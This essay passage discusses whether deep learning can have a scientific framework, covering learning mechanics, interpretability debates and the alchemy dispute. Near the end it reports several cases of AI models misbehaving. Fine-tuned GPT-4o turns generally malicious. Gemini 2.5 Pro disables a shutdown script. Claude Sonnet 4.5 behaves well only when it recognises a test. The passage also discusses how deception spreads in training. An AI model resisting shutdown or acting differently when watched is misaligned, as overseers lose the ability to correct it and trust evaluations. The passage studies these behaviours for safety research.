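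Deep learning could also take biology as its model and still have a conceptual framework. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection used hardly any mathematics, yet it connected fossils, anatomy and the distribution of species. A similar framework for deep learning might explain why networks have the parts they do without predicting those parts in advance.

### Physics, biology and psychology

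Simon and colleagues try to accommodate all these approaches by dividing the science of deep learning into levels. Their learning mechanics would be its physics, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of models' capabilities, personalities and goals its psychology. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they expect each level to help the others. For example, theorists could work out when interpretability researchers are right to assume that only a few features matter for any one input.

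A framework may need more than one level of explanation. In 2025 Betley and other researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. A psychological description, that the model had taken on a malicious character, explains these answers better than a list of parameter changes. OpenAI researchers later found features associated with such a character, which they could use to increase or reduce the behaviour. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that they could train a model to have only the narrow bad habit, but that general malice needed smaller changes to the parameters and withstood random noise better. Singular learning theory also measures a solution by how well it tolerates noise, so explanations at different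 levels might connect in this case.

Simon and colleagues draw what they acknowledge is a rough comparison between their levels and those of the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. For the network that adds modulo 113, these would be addition, the rotation of points on a circle, and the weights. All three levels describe the finished network but not how training produced it, which is the main subject of learning mechanics.

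In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen usefully separated four questions about a behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an animal's lifetime, what it is good for and how it evolved. Research on circuits explains how a network works, and learning mechanics explains how it develops. Computational mechanics mostly concerns what a network's behaviour is good for, since it starts from what an ideal predictor would need.

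### Rivals or parts of one framework

Some of these theories can apply to the same network without contradicting each other, because they answer different questions about it. The addition network memorised its training examples long before it could add new pairs. Once the memorised solution and the circular method fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula favours the one with the smaller λ. That should be the circular method, because it needs less information than a table of answers. But the formula doesn't explain why gradient descent evidently reached the memorised solution first. We need a theory of motion to explain the delay, while λ could explain why the network eventually settled on the circular method.

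The theories compete when they explain the same event differently. If a network learns two skills in separate stages, the free energy formula explains the order by the skills' complexity and the amount of data. In the deep linear network, by contrast, the gap between stages depended on the size of the starting weights. Researchers could test this by varying only the starting weights while keeping the data and final solutions the same. If the gap changed, λ could not be the whole explanation.

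A single framework would need quantities that appear in more than one of these theories, and there are a few candidates. The replicator equation describes both the spread of a trait and the growth of a Bayesian learner's confidence, though GRPO departs from it through the factor π. Researchers have used λ to track both whole networks and individual attention heads. The directions in which transformers store separate beliefs might also provide a better definition of a feature. But these connections are much looser than the one between temperature and the average energy of molecules in a gas, which lets physicists substitute one quantity for the other in calculations.

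For now, deep learning seems more likely to have several partly connected frameworks than a single one. The most important missing connection is a description of the data. To calculate beliefs, we need to know the hidden states behind a text, and the loss landscape that determines λ also depends on the text. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to measure how much reward each behaviour earns on a particular set of tasks. Each theory works best on artificial data because researchers know exactly how they made it.

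## Whether a framework is possible and worth having

Artificial data is convenient for theorists because a known rule generates every example. Much of what people know about the real world follows no such rule. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so no law can shorten the list. A network that can answer questions about balloons must store such facts in its weights, along with similar facts about everything else, so it may have no short description.

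### Networks full of irregular detail

Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be at least as hard to summarise as the game of Go. They compare Go with tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any few rules help a little but leave out much that would help more. Lillicrap and Kording also report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the smaller networks.

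Lillicrap and Kording think that, in one sense, people understand deep learning quite well. A program that defines and trains an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines, and someone who understands those lines can change them to solve a new problem. They therefore treat a network's architecture, loss and learning rule as the compact account of it. This favours a framework for how networks are trained over one for what trained networks compute.

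They also suggest a demanding test, which is whether people with a good language for describing trained networks could use it to write a strong Go program directly, without training a network. People have met this standard for the network that adds modulo 113, since a formula with five waves does the task slightly better than the network, but nobody has done the same for a network that plays Go or recognises photographs.

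In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument against looking for circuits. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture the model, they suggest, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. A longer summary would still leave out rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

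This is a strong argument against a complete description that people could grasp, but a weaker one against a framework. Suppose a network has memorised the seven-digit phone numbers of a million people. If the numbers are random, no description of the whole network can be much shorter than 23 million bits, or 2.9 megabytes. Yet we can explain in one sentence that the network matches a name to an entry and outputs the number stored there. From that, we could predict that it will fail on a name it has never seen. Similarly, Newton's laws don't contain the masses and positions of the planets, which astronomers have to measure.

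The phone book is an easy case because one mechanism handles every entry. A language model might have a different mechanism for each kind of fact. Even the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided into pieces used about 10,000 of them, far too many for a textbook to describe one by one.

Computational irreducibility, the basis of Wolfram's doubts, is a separate obstacle. If we can learn what a network will do only by running it, even a compact description of the network might not let us predict its behavior. This limits exact predictions more than rough ones. Forecasters can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January next year, even though they can't predict the weather there on a given day.

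### What makes physics simple

The physicist Dan Roberts offers a reason to expect more order than this. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, starts from the number of measurements that a physical theory needs. If any group of particles could interact, and each group had its own strength of interaction, physicists would have to measure every one of those strengths. Each further restriction on the interactions makes the task easier. With 20 particles, the numbers are as follows:

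| Which particles interact | Strengths to measure |
|---|---|
| Any group of two or more | 1,048,555 |
| Any pair | 190 |
| Only neighbours, with the particles in a ring | 20 |
| Only neighbours, all with the same strength | 1 |

In the first case, the number roughly doubles with each extra particle. Physicists would have to do nearly every possible experiment to learn the theory, which would be only a table of the results. In the last case, a single measurement is enough for a ring of any size. Roberts calls the general principle sparsity, meaning that a useful theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it describes.

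Roberts argues that successful networks must also depend on some kind of structure. There are 512 possible black-and-white images with nine pixels, and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort those images into two classes. If every way of sorting them were equally likely, no learning method could do better than guessing on images it hadn't seen. Real networks do much better than guessing, so the tasks they learn must be a tiny, orderly fraction of the possible ones.

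To describe this order, Roberts replaces the parameters with quantities that measure how a network's outputs on different inputs vary together. In an infinitely wide network of the lazy kind, pairs of inputs are enough, so n training examples require about n² quantities. A network of finite width also has interactions among groups of four, which require about n⁴ quantities. These interactions matter more as the ratio of depth to width grows. Roberts argues that this ratio should be small but not zero, because a network can't learn new representations when the ratio is zero and becomes unstable when it is large.

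For 1,000 examples, n² is a million and n⁴ is a trillion. A trillion is tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the approximate number of possible groups, but more than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A description can therefore be sparse in Roberts's sense and still be much too long for a person to use.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that the success of physics carries over. The atoms of a gas are all alike and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and keep traces of events since birth. In Roberts's count, this sameness reduces 20 measurements to one. Transformers do reuse the same weights at every position in a text, but what a model has learned about balloons need not resemble what it has learned about clocks.

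Averages can still be simple when the details hardly affect them. A scaling law predicts a model's loss over billions of tokens without information about any particular topic. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour higher-level descriptions, noting that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity across many units and uses them to strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty. But a description of general patterns can also miss rare cases, which is their own objection to summaries of circuits.

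### The alchemy dispute

A framework might be possible but not worth the effort, since engineers have made enormous progress without one. Machine learning researchers argued about this in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted a "test of time" award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In his speech, he compared current practice to alchemy, because researchers relied on methods that worked for reasons they didn't understand.

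In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought blaming engineers for the missing theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also warned that demands for theory had done harm before, when researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

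A critic quoted by VentureBeat rejected the comparison with earlier inventions, arguing that engineers understood the basic mechanisms of the natural science behind them. An engineer can design a dam of any size because the theory of water flow applies at every size. This may be true of modern dams, but engineers built the first working steam engines more than a century before Carnot's theory.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the problem was teaching. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers share their insights with newcomers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to run controlled tests, as physicists do, instead of trying things until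 a benchmark score improved.

The addendum also corrected one of the speech's examples, in which a change in rounding had ruined a network's training. The change had turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of past gradient sizes. When the setting is 1, new gradients don't change the average, so it stays at its starting value of zero. The failure was therefore an ordinary division-by-zero bug. Rahimi and Recht kept other examples, including one in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

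They also observed that engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so a faster optimiser may produce a network that does worse on new data. This affects the argument's fourth premise. Theorists study networks that engineers selected in this way, so some regularities may hold because engineers discarded the designs that violated them. Those regularities could disappear when engineers change the training method.

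Since 2017, progress in AI has largely supported LeCun's claim that engineering can come first. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory, concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice, but argue that partial theories are already useful. Their examples include rules for hyperparameters, methods that trace a model's output to particular training examples, and some newer optimisers. A full theory could also establish limits that trial and error can't. Thermodynamics let engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of any steam engine, but nobody can calculate a comparable limit for a language model with a given amount of data and computing power.

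### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

A similar dispute divides interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda worked out how the small network adds on a circle, and later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for work that serves a specific safety goal and can be tested on today's models. By July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda already had the more modest hope that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be useful alongside other methods.

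Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers made the reconstructions more accurate but couldn't say how much accuracy would be enough, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more by trying the method on practical tasks, where the results were often poor. They also cite "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one part, so removing it doesn't reveal what it did.

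Every project now needs a proxy task, which is a measurable problem in current models that resembles a problem expected in future ones. The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network, that the behaviour came from two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

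Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued the opposite in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He said that full understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming, and that knowing why a safety method works is more likely to remain useful when models change. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by switching settings until the problem goes away, without being able to predict when it will return.

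The two sides would measure success differently. For the pragmatists, a method succeeds if it solves a task better than simpler methods do, and the task can be stated without interpretability terms. Gao would replace a feature's activations with values calculated from its written explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check that the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao favors using weaker tests for now and gradually making them harder.

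He can point to some progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and units. But they had to train new models with very few connections to do this, so the comparison is not entirely fair, as Gao acknowledges.

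A commenter on Gao's post objected that AI models inherit much of the world's detail, more than any person could hold in mind. The commenter argued that being certain of the answer to even one question would require proving that nothing elsewhere in the model could change it. If Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter saw little difference between his goal and the pragmatic one.

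A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected to the pragmatists' approach by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, while considering only plans that might work within ten years. This is a fair point about usefulness, but Newton could test his ideas long before anyone could use them, by comparing the Moon's acceleration with a stone's in a single calculation. Google DeepMind would allow a test of that kind, because a proxy task can be a prediction that might turn out wrong, as long as understanding the phenomenon matters for safety.

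The more serious drawback is that this approach discourages the study of simple systems. The team is wary of toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not appear in advanced systems. That caution would make work on the addition network or on deep linear networks hard to justify. Yet most of the quantities in learning mechanics come from simple cases like these, as mechanics relied on pendulums and falling stones. A pragmatic programme is therefore a good way to solve known problems but a less promising way to find new concepts.

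### Whether a model is deceiving its users

For safety, people most want to predict particular kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot deceiving its users. The parameters, losses and curvatures of learning mechanics seem remote from such behaviour. Simon and colleagues reply that research at different levels can connect the two, and that regulators will struggle to control a technology that nobody can describe clearly. We can judge this reply by asking what each kind of research contributes to detecting deception.

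A model's behaviour alone can be misleading. In 2025, Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When the team subtracted this direction from the activations, the model behaved badly in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

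The researchers got this valuable result without any general theory, but it is hard to be sure what they had removed. The subtraction might have had side effects that caused some of the bad behaviour. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't bring out the same behaviour. The researchers could not choose the direction that produced the most misconduct, because misconduct was what they wanted to measure. They needed a separate way to measure whether the model had recognised the test, much as physicists can measure a force on a spring at rest before using it to predict motion.

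Learning mechanics could help here indirectly. Simon and colleagues want it to establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction in the activations. If recognising a test involves several directions, subtracting one may leave the rest in place, and a theory could help researchers anticipate this. But Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, so they can't yet offer much of this help.

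The theory of how traits spread in reinforcement learning is more relevant to the question. Under the GRPO rule, a behaviour grows in proportion to how often it occurs and how much reward it earns. An engineer could use the rule to predict whether a new reward would make a known kind of lie more common, but would first have to measure how often the model already tells it. If tests wrongly put the starting share at zero, the rule predicts that the lie will never spread, even though a true share of 8 percent could grow quickly. The objection is therefore mostly right about present theories of training. Engineers could use them to predict how deception spreads, but would need other methods to recognise it.

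### Whether AI will supply the concepts

Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that people might never understand a network trained on a complex task, but that a future superhuman AI might. Some people conclude that human researchers shouldn't work on a theory, because AI will find one first. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that AI is more likely to make breakthroughs alongside expert humans than in isolation. They add that people will need a theory they can read to oversee AI, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.

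The objection partly depends on whether AI could invent concepts, not just prove theorems. Someone who wants to prove a theorem starts with an exact statement, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. But nobody could have given Newton an exact statement of the concept of mass and asked him to find it. People can judge a concept's value only later, when they use it to solve problems that played no part in its invention.

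But the two abilities overlap, because a hard proof can require new ideas. Some inventions are easy to check. For example, a better training method reaches a lower loss with the same computing power, so an AI system could look for one by trial and error. A new concept may bring no measurable benefit at first, as in Patel's example of the shift from Ptolemy to Copernicus.

The experiments on rediscovering mechanics give mixed evidence. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits very well but did not follow Newton's law when they had it predict forces. AI-Newton arrived at a concept of mass, but only after people had chosen its experiments and given it a suitable language. For deep learning, an AI system would also have to work out which experiments to run and what to measure. The transformer and AI-Newton were both small and specialised, so we can't infer from them what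 the strongest current models could do.

If AI does find better concepts, people may be able to learn them, as chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. They could also test a concept they couldn't fully follow, for example by measuring the new quantity in two independent ways or using it to predict the behaviour of a network the AI had never examined. Huygens accepted Newton's inverse-square force while calling universal attraction absurd, so people can use a theory before they find it intelligible. A theory meant to show whether an AI system is deceptive needs more caution, because the system proposing it could be the one under suspicion. In that case, people would have to choose the tests themselves.
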